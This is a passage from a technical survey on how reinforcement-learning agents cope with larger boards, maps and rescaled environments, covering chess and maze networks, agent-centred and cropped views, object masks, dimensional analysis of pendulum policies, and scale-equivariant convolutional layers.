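The gap was larger in chess. Rigaux and Kashima trained AlphaGateau on 5-by-5 chess for 100 iterations, each a batch of games against itself followed by a weight update. Its Elo rating on the standard board was then 807. A couple of iterations of training there raised the rating to 1181, and 100 iterations raised it to 1876. By the Elo formula, the untuned agent would score about 0.2% of the points against the final one.

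A scaled-down AlphaZero trained only on the standard board reached 667 after 500 iterations, so 807 is a good result. Rigaux and Kashima suggest that the agent learned general rules of chess on the small board. I would be cautious about that, because the program gives the network much of this information. Every edge has features that encode whether the move is legal and which kinds of piece could make it. The evidence also comes from only one training run for each model.

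In one game, the agent that Rigaux and Kashima trained on 5-by-5 chess seemed to undervalue its knight on the large board. They suspect the reason is that knights are less useful when space is tight. Move counts on an empty board support only half of this explanation. A knight does have more moves on the large board, an average of 5.3 compared with 3.8 on the small one, but a bishop gains more, going from 4.8 to 8.8. The value of a piece depends on the size of the board, and an agent that has learned these values at one size will need to revise them at another.

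Rigaux and Kashima built on earlier work by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, who in 2021 combined AlphaZero with a graph network that could process Othello boards from 5 to 16 cells wide. The combined system trained ten times faster than the AlphaZero baseline and also worked for Gomoku. Its graph followed the grid of the board, so the network acted mainly as a convolutional network that accepts boards of any size. This seems to be enough for games in which a move is a single cell.

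### Why more search may not help

All the board-game agents above use tree search, and the search applies the exact rules of the larger board. One might expect extra search to make up for a network that misjudges unfamiliar positions. The obstacle is that the network also guides the search. In Fujita's version of AlphaZero, each simulation picks the move with the highest value of

Q + C × p × √N / (1 + n),

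where Q is the average result of the move so far, p is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and C is a constant. An untried move starts with Q = 0. If C = 1 and the network gives a winning move a probability of only 0.001, the move's total is 0.01 after 100 simulations and about 0.03 after 1,000. The search will ignore it as long as some other move looks even slightly favourable.

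Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, found a failure of this kind. Players try to get four in a row on a 7-by-7 board with one blocked cell, and the first player can always win with correct play. AlphaZero learned to win with the block in the centre, but failed when the block was elsewhere. For some positions of the block, it still failed with more simulations. Plain tree search, which has no network to misdirect it, won in both cases. Training with at least two positions of the block made AlphaZero generalize better. The experiment did not change the size of the board, but a network that misjudges a larger board could misdirect the search in the same way.

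### From 12-by-12 to 32-by-32 maps

In the strategy game Lux, two teams of workers gather fuel and build cities, which collapse if they run out of fuel at night. The team with more city tiles at the end wins. In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on 12-by-12 maps and then moved it to 32-by-32 maps without further training. The network receives the whole map and outputs an action for every cell that contains a unit.

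The workers still collected resources, supplied their cities and sometimes built around woods to protect them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the network played both sides, so it is evidence that these skills survived the move but doesn't measure the network's strength against other opponents. With further training on the large maps, the network won 90% of its games against the program that had won a public Lux competition. A network trained on the large maps from the start won only 20% after 1.6 million games. The paper reports that the further training lasted about 1 million games in one place and 1.8 million in another, so it is unclear exactly how much training this saved. Training is also faster on small maps, since simulating a game takes 2.5 times as long on the large map and updating the network takes 5 times as long.

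The network's design may explain why local skills carried over more easily than strategy. It has 16 main convolutional layers with filters 5 cells wide. Each layer passes information two cells further, so information can travel 32 cells in any direction, far enough to cross the large map. But on the small map, no two cells are more than 11 columns apart, so the network never had to learn how to respond to something 25 columns away.

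Totals on larger maps can also exceed the range seen in training. The network receives each team's number of city tiles, divided by 100. In training on a 12-by-12 map, which has 144 cells, this input cannot exceed 1.44. On a 32-by-32 map, a team can have up to about 1,000 units. A team can build new units only up to its number of city tiles, so the input can then be around 10.

Larger maps also change which plans are possible. A game lasts at most 360 turns, and a worker without a road moves one cell every two turns by day. It can cross a 12-by-12 map in about 22 turns but would need more than 250 to cross a 128-by-128 map. Chen and colleagues trained a network on 32-by-32 maps and tested it on larger ones without further training. On a 64-by-64 map, it coordinated more than a thousand units on one side. On a 128-by-128 map, it still showed familiar skills, but the distances and the wait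 between moves kept it from filling the map with cities.

### Pursuit through unfamiliar cities

In a pursuit game on a graph, several pursuers try to catch an evader, and all of them move from node to node along the edges. Distance matters because the pursuers have to cut off escape routes that may be far away. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 152 graphs of artificial dungeons, averaging about 152 nodes each, and tested them on ten other graphs without further training. Two pursuers had 128 steps to get one of them next to an evader that played an optimal strategy.

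| Test graph | Success of trained pursuers | Success when heading straight for the evader | Average steps optimal pursuers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 100% | 100% | 12.3 |
| Scotland Yard board | 99% | 17% | 15.1 |
| Downtown map | 99% | 17% | 14.2 |
| Times Square | 98% | 14% | 16.5 |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 81% | 23.4 |
| Big Ben | 91% | 13% | 27.9 |
| Sydney Opera House | 74% | 13% | 26.9 |
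| Sagrada Familia | 66% | 4% | 21.9 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 2% | 25.6 |
| The Bund | 60% | 13% | 25.3 |

Optimal pursuers always succeed on all ten graphs, so the failures in the last four rows are failures of the trained policy. Chase length alone does not explain these failures. Optimal pursuers take more than 20 steps on each of those four graphs, but they take longest in the area around Big Ben, where the trained pursuers succeeded 91% of the time. The layout of the streets must matter too, and these results do not show how much of the drop is due to size.

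Six pursuers did better on the four difficult graphs, with success rates of 85% to 96%, although three pursuers had to be next to the evader at once to catch it. The evader's strategy was only approximately optimal in this version, which may have made the evader easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also report that their pursuer policy can work on graphs with more than 1,000 nodes.

Much of the policy's ability to handle new graphs seems to come from its input. For each node, the network receives the length of the shortest path to every pursuer and to the evader. An ordinary algorithm calculates these lengths before play begins, taking as many steps as the graph requires, and repeats the calculation if the graph changes. Without them, the network would have difficulty relating distant nodes, because it has the same six main attention layers on every graph and each layer passes information only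 between neighbours. When Lu and colleagues replaced the path lengths with coordinates and markers for the agents, performance on new graphs fell sharply.

### Networks that repeat a step as often as needed

A network can also do this repeated work itself by reusing the same layers. For example, a maze without loops can be solved by filling in every open cell that has walls on three sides, except the start and the goal. Filled cells then count as walls, and the step is repeated until nothing changes and only the path from start to goal remains. The rule depends only on a cell and its neighbours, and it works for a maze of any size. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the blind alleys. An alley 50 cells long takes 50 rounds to fill, so a network with a fixed number of layers would run out of rounds if the alley were long enough.

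In 2022, Bansal and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers in each round, on small mazes. When run for more rounds, the networks solved mazes far larger than any in their training. Earlier networks of this kind got worse when they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues prevented this by supplying the original maze again in every round and by training the networks in a way that discouraged rules tied to a particular number of rounds. The maze results are much stronger evidence of generalization to larger sizes than the board game results, but the task is easier in that the maze does not change while the network works on it and there is no opponent.

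In 2024, Knutson and colleagues found that even when such networks solved larger mazes, they could still fail on mazes that differed in other ways, such as having loops. The filling rule can also fail on mazes with loops, because a cell on a loop always has at least two open sides. The rule never fills in such a cell, so more than one route can remain. A method can therefore work at every size and still rely on something else that all the training mazes had in common, though this does not mean that the networks had learned the filling rule.

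## Rewriting the input in relative units

The pursuit policy of Lu and colleagues handled unfamiliar cities largely because an ordinary algorithm had already converted each map into path lengths. More generally, a rewriting step can remove unwanted variation from the observation before the network receives it. Call this step g, and let T be a transformation that should make no difference. If g(Tx) = g(x) for every observation x, then any policy that receives only g(x) is invariant under T, whatever its weights, because its input is the same for x and Tx. The network does not have to learn the invariance, and the training data need not contain transformed examples.

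Shrinking every frame to 84 by 84 pixels rewrites the input in this way and removes most of the effect of an image zoom. If the right action changes along with the observation, the program also has to convert the policy's output back to the original units, which makes the whole system equivariant.

The function g may map two observations that require different actions to the same input. More training cannot fix this, because the network never receives the information that distinguishes them.

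### Views centred on the agent

In a view centred on the agent, the player's figure stays at one point of the picture and everything else moves around it. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) gives the goal's position in such a view as

R(p_goal − p),

where p is the agent's position and R is a rotation that depends on the direction the agent is facing. The subtraction removes the agent's location and the rotation removes its heading, so a goal three metres straight ahead always has the same coordinates. An agent can then reuse what it learned in one place when it is somewhere else. The price is the overall view of the scene, which might help several agents coordinate.

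In Charniak's experiments, the network takes in a 7-by-7 board as a list of 49 cells, numbered from 0, and has separate weights for each cell. When the agent learns not to walk into the left-hand wall from row 2, it adjusts the weights for cell 15. In row 4 the agent is in cell 29, so it has to learn this again. In the centred view, the agent is always in cell 60 and a wall on its left is always in cell 59, so learning about the wall in one row helps in every row.

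With a centred view, agents trained with REINFORCE on 16 combinations of start and goal completed 90% of games with goals in new places, compared with 28% with the ordinary view. With one training combination, centring the view raised the figure from 18% to 35%. Agents with the centred view needed less variety in training, but they still needed some.

A view centred on the agent can show the whole board wherever the agent stands. Charniak achieved this by surrounding the board with empty cells. For a board g cells wide, the view must be 2g − 3 cells wide, so a board of width 7 needs a view of width 11, and the network needs weights for 121 cells instead of 49. The input still grows with the board, so this network could not accept a larger board.

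In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues tested centring and two other input changes on arcade games played from pixels. Rotation turns the picture so that the player's figure always faces up, and the program converts the chosen action back to the game's original orientation before sending it. Cropping keeps only a small square around the figure, for example 5 by 5 cells. They used A2C with a convolutional network similar to the 2015 Atari network, and trained three models for each combination of changes.

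In Zelda, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. Simple Zelda has only the key and the door, which are always to the player's left in training and to the right in the test. In Boulderdash, the player must collect ten diamonds among falling boulders, and in Solarfox, a constantly moving ship must collect diamonds without touching the border. Agents trained on 1,190 levels of Simple Zelda but on only five levels of each of the other games. The table shows how often they won on levels they had not seen in training.

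| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 86.1% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 90.7% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 86.4% |

All the agents won nearly every training level of Simple Zelda, but those with the ordinary view had only learned to go left. Rotating the view interferes with this rule because the figure starts each game facing a random direction and the picture turns with it. "Left" in the game can then be any direction in the picture, so the agent has to find the key.

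Rotation did not have this effect at first. The agents still went left, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents were working out the original direction from the pixels of the player's figure, which had turned with the rest of the picture. Replacing the figure with a plain square removed the clue. A rewriting step can therefore fail if it leaves even a small trace of the variation it is supposed to remove.

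In Zelda, only agents with cropped views won more than about 1% of the new levels. Ye and colleagues suggest that the small area around the player varies much less between levels than the whole layout does. Even the best agents won only 22% of the new levels, compared with about 66% of the five training levels, so they still relied heavily on details of the training levels.

The other two games show that the right view depends on the task. Centring helped greatly in Solarfox, where the player needs to know how far away the border and the bullets are. Rotation alone made Solarfox harder to learn, lowering wins on the training levels from 88% to 30%. The Boulderdash results reveal little about any of the views, because no agent won more than 30% of its training levels. One likely reason for the low win rates is that the input doesn't include the number of diamonds collected.

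Every cropped view in these experiments was also centred, so the table cannot show the effect of cropping alone. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), grid-world agents with a 5-by-5 view centred on themselves did significantly better on the test than agents with a fixed 9-by-9 view, although they found the training task harder. In control experiments, limiting what the agent could see without centring the view did not produce the same gain. This suggests that the agent's constant place in the picture matters most, though in Zelda centring without cropping brought almost no improvement.

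People do not necessarily benefit from a view centred on their own position. For a coin-collecting game, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) gave artificial agents such a view, extending five cells in each direction. Human players found this kind of view confusing in pilot tests, so they saw a fixed view of the room instead.

### What cropping removes

Cropping has an advantage when the grid is enlarged, which Ye and colleagues did not test. An 11-by-11 crop has 121 cells whether the board is 20 or 200 cells wide, so even a network with a fully connected layer can process it. Far from the walls, a crop of a large board may also look the same as a crop of a small one.

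This is a problem when the best action depends on something outside the crop. The ball in row 8 from the first section required opposite moves on boards of 10 and 20 rows. The paddle's centre is in row 9 and the ball is five columns away. An 11-by-11 crop around the paddle contains the ball and, on the small board, the edge just above row 10. The crops from the two boards therefore differ, and one policy can play both correctly. A 5-by-5 crop leaves out the ball, so no policy could use that crop to choose the right move on either board.

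Ye and colleagues give the example of an enemy that the player has to kill before it grows stronger. If the enemy is outside the crop, the agent cannot know to look for it. A memory of earlier observations might help, but only if the enemy has been in view before.

Neither cropping nor centring removes the effect of scale. If everything in the scene doubles in size, p_goal − p becomes twice as long, and rotating it does not change its length. A crop with a fixed number of pixels covers half as much of the scene in each direction and shows everything at twice the familiar size.

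### Masks and lists of objects

Another way to rewrite the input is to keep the objects and discard the rest of the picture. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) call their version OCCAM in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. To make an object mask, a detector draws a rectangle around each object, and the program blacks out everything outside the rectangles. A binary mask also fills each rectangle with white, which removes the object's appearance but keeps its position and the size of its box. A class mask instead fills each rectangle with a shade that depends on the type of object. "Planes" put each type in a separate black-and-white image.

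Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents with these inputs and with ordinary greyscale frames, then tested them on altered games. In one test they changed the boxers' colours in Boxing. In another they altered Riverraid, where the player flies a jet along a winding, branching river, so that the river was a straight channel of constant width.

| Input | Boxing, original | Boxing, new colours | Riverraid, original | Riverraid, straight river |
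|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale frames | 96.3 | −2.4 | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 97.1 | 76.8 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 98.6 | 96.2 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| Class masks | 97.4 | 96.9 | 8,160 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7,954 | 2,932 |

In Boxing, the new colours matter less the more completely the input hides the boxers' appearance. Binary masks, class masks and planes leave almost no difference for the network to respond to. In Riverraid, the masks remove the river banks, which the player needs to see, because the river is not one of the detected objects. The agents still did well in the original game, apparently because they had memorised the river's course, but that didn't help once the river changed. The agents with greyscale frames could see the new banks, and their performance dropped much less.

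A mask also depends on how the program classifies objects. When Blüml and colleagues turned the enemies in Amidar into pigs, the score of agents using planes dropped from 526 to 108, while agents using binary masks were unaffected. This may be because the pigs ended up in the wrong plane or in none, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

A list of objects discards even more information. In this study, the network received each object's properties, such as position and size, as numbers taken from the last two frames. Agents with lists scored a perfect 100 in both versions of Boxing. In the altered Pong, where the opponent stands still only while the ball travels towards the agent, they lost every point, whereas agents with masks, which still show the opponent's paddle, averaged between 8 and 20. Blüml and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring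 pixels, make it easier to use the ball because it touches the agent's own paddle.

None of the altered games in this study changes the size of the objects or the field. Masks should offer limited protection against such changes, because they preserve the position and size of every box in pixels. If the program shrank a larger field to fit the usual frame, the boxes would be smaller than in training. A list of pixel coordinates has the same problem.

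### Which length to divide by

Dividing every distance by a length from the same game expresses the input without pixels, but the choice of length matters. Suppose the paddle is 8 pixels long, the court is 80 pixels high, and the agent moves up whenever the ball will arrive more than 4 pixels above the paddle's centre. In this game, 4 pixels equals 0.5 paddle lengths or 0.05 court heights, so the agent behaves the same way whichever unit the rule uses. In each game below, the ball will pass just above the paddle, and the right move is up.

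| Version | Ball above centre | Paddle length | Court height | Rule in pixels (more than 4) | Rule in paddle lengths (more than 0.5) | Rule in court heights (more than 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 8 | 80 | up | up | up |
| Image at half size | 3 | 4 | 40 | stay, misses | up | up |
| Court twice as high | 6 | 8 | 160 | up | up | stay, misses |
| Paddle half as long | 3 | 4 | 80 | stay, misses | up | stay, misses |

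Measuring distances in paddle lengths works in every version of the game because the paddle covers the ball only if the ball is within half a paddle length of the paddle's centre. Measuring in court heights corrects for image zoom but introduces a new error when the court grows and the paddle doesn't. Dividing by a convenient length, such as the width of the screen, can therefore make an agent worse at handling a larger court.

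Even the right length is not enough if speeds change, because dividing by a length leaves the unit of time in place.

### Buckingham's theorem

Dimensional analysis is a way to find all the ratios that matter. The dimension of a mechanical quantity is a combination of mass M, length L and time T. A speed has dimension L/T, an acceleration L/T², and a torque (a turning force) M L²/T². Switching from metres to centimetres changes the numbers but not what happens, so a physical law can always be written in terms of combinations in which the units cancel, called dimensionless groups.

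Under Buckingham's 1914 theorem, a law that relates n quantities involving d independent dimensions can usually be expressed with only n − d dimensionless groups. *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies this to policies, treating the best action as a quantity that depends on the state and the context.

One example is a motor that has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The action is the torque τ, and the state is the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The context contains the mass m, the length l, the gravitational acceleration g, the motor's torque limit τ_max and a parameter q that sets how heavily the task penalizes errors in position compared with torque. In Girard's version, q has units of torque. These eight quantities involve three dimensions, so five dimensionless groups should be enough.

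To find the groups, choose three quantities that together contain all three dimensions independently, here m, l and g. Then multiply each of the others by whatever powers of these three make its units cancel. For the angular velocity, which has dimension 1/T, the combination is

ω × mᵃ × lᵇ × gᶜ, with dimension Mᵃ × Lᵇ⁺ᶜ × T⁻¹⁻²ᶜ.

All the exponents have to be zero, which gives a = 0, c = −1/2 and b = 1/2. The group is ω√(l/g). The angle already has no units, and each of the three torques needs dividing by mgl, the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. The best policy can therefore take the form

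τ/(mgl) = F(θ, ω√(l/g), τ_max/(mgl), q/(mgl)).

The function now takes four inputs instead of seven, and the groups are invariant under a change of units. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) describes the general procedure, which is to convert the task to dimensionless form, solve it there, and convert the answer back. The result is exactly equivariant under a change of units, whatever learning method solves the task.

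The procedure applies to a policy only if the policy's inputs and outputs are physical quantities. Girard gives chess as a case where it does not apply. A larger chessboard has no masses or forces to divide by, so dimensional analysis does not help with the grid enlargements described in the previous section.

### A pendulum twice as long

Pendulums of different sizes are dynamically similar if their two context groups, τ_max/(mgl) and q/(mgl), agree. They then share the same function F of angle and velocity, so a policy for one can be converted into a policy for the other. Pascoa and colleagues write the conversion as a chain of steps, which amounts to

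π₂(x) = A₂⁻¹ A₁ π₁(S₁⁻¹ S₂ x).

Here π₁ is the policy for the old system and π₂ is the policy for the new one. S₂ makes the new system's observation dimensionless, and S₁⁻¹ converts it into the corresponding observation on the old system. π₁ then chooses an action, which A₁ makes dimensionless and A₂⁻¹ converts into an action for the new system. This doesn't require access to the internals of π₁, which can be a neural network or a table of stored values.

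For the pendulum, the formula becomes

π₂(θ, ω) = (m₂l₂g₂ / m₁l₁g₁) × π₁(θ, ω√(l₂g₁ / l₁g₂)).

In the simulations by Pascoa and colleagues, the original pendulum has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 2 m, and g is 10 m/s². If the length doubles to 4 m and nothing else in the formula changes, the program doubles the old policy's torque and multiplies the velocity it feeds to the policy by √2, about 1.41. For example, when the long pendulum is moving at 1 radian per second, the program gives the policy a velocity of 1.41 and leaves the angle unchanged. If the policy outputs 3 N m, the motor applies 6 N m. The velocity needs correcting because a longer pendulum swings more slowly, so a given speed is faster relative to its natural motion.

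The converted policy is certain to be optimal only if the rest of the task changes to match. Pascoa and colleagues include the episode length and two cost weights in the context, one for the angle and one for the torque. Their scaling rules give the following values.

| Quantity | Original pendulum | Similar pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 m | 4 m |
| Torque limit | 8 N m | 16 N m |
| Episode length | 10 s | 14.1 s |
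| Cost weight on angle | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cost weight on torque | 0.01 | 0.0018 |

The cost weights change so that equivalent movements have the same total cost. The long pendulum uses twice the torque for 1.41 times as long. The cost depends on squared torque, which is four times as large, so the torque part of the cost would grow by a factor of about 5.7 (4 × 1.41). Dividing the weight by 5.7 cancels this growth.

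If the torque limit stays at 8 N m, the pendulums are no longer similar. The motor can supply 40% of the torque needed to hold the original pendulum horizontal, but only 20% for the longer one. The converted policy would sometimes output 16 N m, and the motor would deliver only 8. With so weak a motor, bringing the longer pendulum up may take extra swings that the old policy never needed.

Girard notes that an exact match is sometimes unnecessary. If the task penalizes torque so heavily that the best policy hardly ever reaches the motor's limit, raising the limit makes almost no difference. If the task instead penalizes position errors very heavily, the best policy nearly always uses full torque in one direction or the other, and the exact penalty hardly matters. In his pendulum task, the first case holds roughly when τ_max/q is above 10, and the second when it is below 0.1. In each case,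 only one of the two context groups has to match.

### Tests on simulated and physical systems

Girard checked the theory by computing nearly optimal policies for nine pendulum tasks. The tasks formed three sets, each with a standard pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy, with torque limits and cost weights adjusted to make the tasks similar. Within each set, the three policies were the same in dimensionless form apart from small numerical errors. This confirms the mathematics, which requires similar tasks to have the same dimensionless policy, but it does not show how useful the method is when tasks are not similar.

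Pascoa and colleagues also tested policies from one context in others, either unchanged or with the conversion. On the simulated pendulum, they varied mass, length and torque limit from a tenth to ten times their original values. The converted policy kept its performance in similar contexts and earned high rewards over a wider range of dissimilar contexts than the unchanged policy. Both policies still worked with a stronger motor because neither needed the extra torque.

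They then trained a policy in simulation and used it on a physical pendulum with a movable weight. The tests used lengths of 0.31, 0.37 (the original) and 0.44 m, along with three masses and three torque limits. The converted policy again did better over more of the contexts. This is evidence that the method tolerates the imperfections of real hardware, but the lengths differed from the original by less than 20%, so it doesn't show that the method works for large changes of size.

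The hardest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorized joints. Pascoa and colleagues took an existing neural-network policy and changed the runner's mass, leg length and body length by factors of up to two. When all proportions stayed the same, the converted policy ran as well as the original. It also outperformed the unchanged policy over a broader range of contexts. They plot these comparisons without overall totals, so the average advantage is hard to estimate.

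The method doesn't help when only body length changes. The conversion for HalfCheetah uses mass, leg length and gravity, which all stay the same, so the converted policy is identical to the original. Because the runner's proportions have changed, performance depends on how well the original policy already tolerated such changes. The policy did better with a longer body than with a shorter one because a longer body makes the runner less likely to flip over.

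Another option is to train in dimensionless form from the start. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) did this in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, using a method that learns a model of the system and uses it to improve the policy. They trained on one pendulum and one cartpole, then changed the mass and length. The dimensionless policies brought the system to rest over a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary policies. The gain was clearer for the cartpole, since the ordinary pendulum policy already worked over a considerable range.

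These results need some caution because not all the groups printed in the paper are dimensionless. For the pendulum, the paper divides torque by mass times gravity, which gives a quantity with units of length, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the correct scaling or one that only partly compensates for a change in length.

Training a policy in dimensionless form has little theoretical advantage over converting a finished one when all the data come from a single system. It is more useful when the data come from systems of several sizes. In *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023) predicted where small robotic cars would stop after braking. The ordinary model received the car's speed, deceleration, steering angle and wheelbase (the distance between its axles). The dimensionless model received only the steering angle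 and the ratio (deceleration × wheelbase)/speed², and predicted distances in wheelbases.

In simulation, a model trained on a car with a wheelbase of 0.35 m predicted the forward position of a car with a wheelbase of 0.85 m. The average error was 37 cm with ordinary inputs and 1.4 cm with dimensionless ones. When the models were trained on data from all three cars, Therrien and colleagues reported that dimensionless inputs improved accuracy by 480% in simulation but only 11% in braking tests with real cars. The simulated cars never skidded, so a few quantities described their motion completely. The behaviour of real tyres on real ground is harder to describe, and the dimensionless groups cannot account for unmeasured influences. The study tested only predictions, but a policy would probably face the same difficulty.

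### A level twice as large

A platform game shows what these rules mean for an enlarged level. Suppose a character runs at 4 m/s and jumps with an upward speed of 5 m/s, and gravity is 10 m/s². Each jump lasts 1 second and covers 4 m. The original level has a gap 1.5 m wide, and the agent has learned to jump 1.5 m before the near edge. The character lands 2.5 m beyond that edge, which is 1 m past the gap.

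Now the level doubles in size while gravity and both speeds stay the same, so the gap is 3 m wide. An agent that still jumps 1.5 m before the edge lands 2.5 m beyond it and falls in. An agent that measures distance in gap widths does even worse. It has learned to jump one gap width before the edge, which is now 3 m, so it lands only 1 m beyond the edge. To clear the gap, the agent must jump less than 1 m before the edge, which is closer than in the original level even though the distances in the level have doubled.

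Dimensional analysis explains why both agents fail. The context consists of the gap's width w, the running speed v, the jumping speed u and gravity g. These four quantities involve only length and time, so there are two groups, u/v and wg/v². Doubling the level leaves u/v at 1.25 but raises wg/v² from about 0.94 to 1.88. The two levels are not similar, so the conversion formula offers no guarantee. The character can cross the gap only if

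wg/v² ≤ 2u/v,

and 2u/v is 2.5 in both levels. A gap of 2.5 m that doubled to 5 m would have a value of about 3.1, and no policy could cross it.

The levels would be similar if both speeds also rose by a factor of √2. The jump would then cover 8 m, and the old policy would work again once the program halved the distances and divided the speeds by √2. Each movement would take √2 times as long, so the time between decisions would have to grow by the same factor.

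If the game's designer will not change the speeds, the agent has to learn about larger values of wg/v². It could do this in a level of the original size with stronger gravity, because doubling the gravity gives the two groups the same values as doubling the size of the level. The program could then convert the agent's policy to the large level, adjusting for the fact that everything there happens half as fast.

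### Measuring the context

The conversion needs the values of the context, and in experiments so far, researchers have supplied them. Charvet and colleagues call the need to measure the context the main weakness of their approach, and Pascoa and colleagues leave a method for estimating it to future work. A wrong estimate would lead to the wrong conversion. For example, a program that mistakes a 4 m pendulum for a 2 m one would make no correction.

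The list of quantities also has to be complete, and *Dimensionless machine learning* discusses unknown constants with dimensions as a limitation. Many platform games cap a character's falling speed. The cap is another speed in the context, so it adds a third group to the two above. If a designer doubled the size of the level and raised the running and jumping speeds by a factor of √2 but forgot the cap, the first two groups would stay the same, but long falls would follow different paths.

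Agents that play from the screen also face the difficulty that pixels have no physical units. They don't need metres or seconds, however, because units cancel in a dimensionless group. If the gap width w is 30 pixels, the running speed v is 4 pixels per frame, and gravity g adds 0.5 pixels per frame to the falling speed each frame, then wg/v² is 30 × 0.5/16, or about 0.94. Redrawing the game at twice the resolution doubles w, v and g, but the group remains about 0.94.

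To calculate this number, a program has to find the gap and the character in the picture and track the character over several frames to estimate its speed and gravity. An object detector like the one in OCCAM could do part of this work. But Girard, Pascoa and colleagues, and Charvet and colleagues all gave their policies quantities such as angles and speeds directly, so their results do not show whether the method would still work with a detector's errors. Some quantities, such as a motor's torque limit, are not visible in the picture. An agent could learn that limit only by pushing hard and observing how the pendulum responds.

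## Building scale symmetry into the network

Converting the input to relative units requires a program that can measure the right lengths and speeds. An alternative is to build the symmetry into the network's weights, so that whatever the network has learned, its response to the original picture determines its response to an enlarged one. The simplest symmetry to build in this way is rotation by quarter turns.

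### Four copies of each filter

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts because it uses the same filter at every position. Cohen and Welling extend this sharing to rotation. Their layer applies each filter in four orientations, but training adjusts only one set of weights per filter, and the other three are rotated copies.

A 2-by-2 filter with 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row responds to brightness above darkness. Turning it clockwise in quarter turns gives three more filters, which respond to brightness on the right, at the bottom and on the left. On a patch with ones in the top row and zeros below, the four filters give 2, 0, −2, 0. A clockwise quarter turn of the patch puts the ones in the right-hand column, and the filters give 0, 2, 0, −2, the same numbers shifted one place to the right, with the last moving to the front. When a whole image is turned, the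 position of each response turns as well.

The first layer therefore produces four feature maps for each filter, one per orientation. A filter in the next layer has weights for all four maps, so the program turns it by rotating each set of weights and moving it to the next map in the cycle. Cohen and Welling prove that such layers are equivariant and can be stacked to any depth. Keeping only the highest of the four numbers at the end makes the output invariant, since the highest is 2 for both patches.

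Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of them, while a network with about as many weights that applied each filter at four orientations misclassified 2.28%. A third version, which kept only the highest of the four responses after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. It had lost information about how the parts of a digit were turned relative to one another, and its higher error than the second network's supports their view that invariance should come late in a network.

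### Copies at several sizes

The same method works for size, up to a point. An earlier section used the filter (−1, 1, 1, −1) to detect a ball two pixels wide in a row of pixels. A copy for a ball twice as wide is (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1), divided by 2 so that the response doesn't grow just because the filter covers more pixels. A third copy doubles the width again and divides by 4. The table gives the highest response of each copy to balls of five widths.

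| Width of ball | Copy for 2 pixels | Copy for 4 pixels | Copy for 8 pixels | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the ball's size moves the responses one column to the right, much as a quarter turn moved them one place around the cycle. Four quarter turns lead back to the start, but repeated doubling or halving never returns to the original size. Each doubling removes the rightmost response and adds a new one on the left. The highest response is the same for balls of 2, 4 and 8 pixels and drops for balls outside that range. Exact invariance to every size would take infinitely many copies.

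Shrinking an image destroys detail, whereas a quarter turn only moves its pixels. Enlarging a small image would require inventing detail, so the theory in *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) treats shrinking as a one-way operation and covers only reductions in size.

Rescaling an image also causes problems at its borders, which rotating a square image by 90 degrees does not. Enlarging the image pushes part of it out of the frame, and shrinking it leaves a margin that the program has to fill.

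### Inside a scale-equivariant layer

Worrall and Welling's network first makes a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image. Level 0 is the original, and each level above it keeps only the detail that would survive another halving in size. With four levels, the top one corresponds to a picture shrunk to an eighth of its original size. The blurring is necessary because keeping every eighth pixel of a sharp picture creates false patterns.

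All the levels keep the full grid of pixels, so the network has to adjust the filter instead. On level k, it spaces the filter's weights 2ᵏ pixels apart. In one dimension, the response at position z is

Σ ψ(y) × f_k(z + 2ᵏy),

where ψ(y) are the filter's weights, f_k is the image at level k, and the sum runs over the positions y in the filter. A filter with three weights uses pixels z − 1, z and z + 1 on level 0, and pixels z − 4, z and z + 4 on level 2. The same three weights therefore respond to a small pattern on the sharp level and to one four times as large on the blurred level.

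Halving the size of the picture moves a response from level 1 to level 0 and halves its distance from the origin. The next layer receives a stack with the same structure and repeats the procedure, so its responses also move down one level.

A filter can also combine neighbouring levels, but the top level has no neighbour above it, and errors spread from there. In tests with random weights, the average mismatch stayed below 1% until the region a unit depends on reached the end of the stack.

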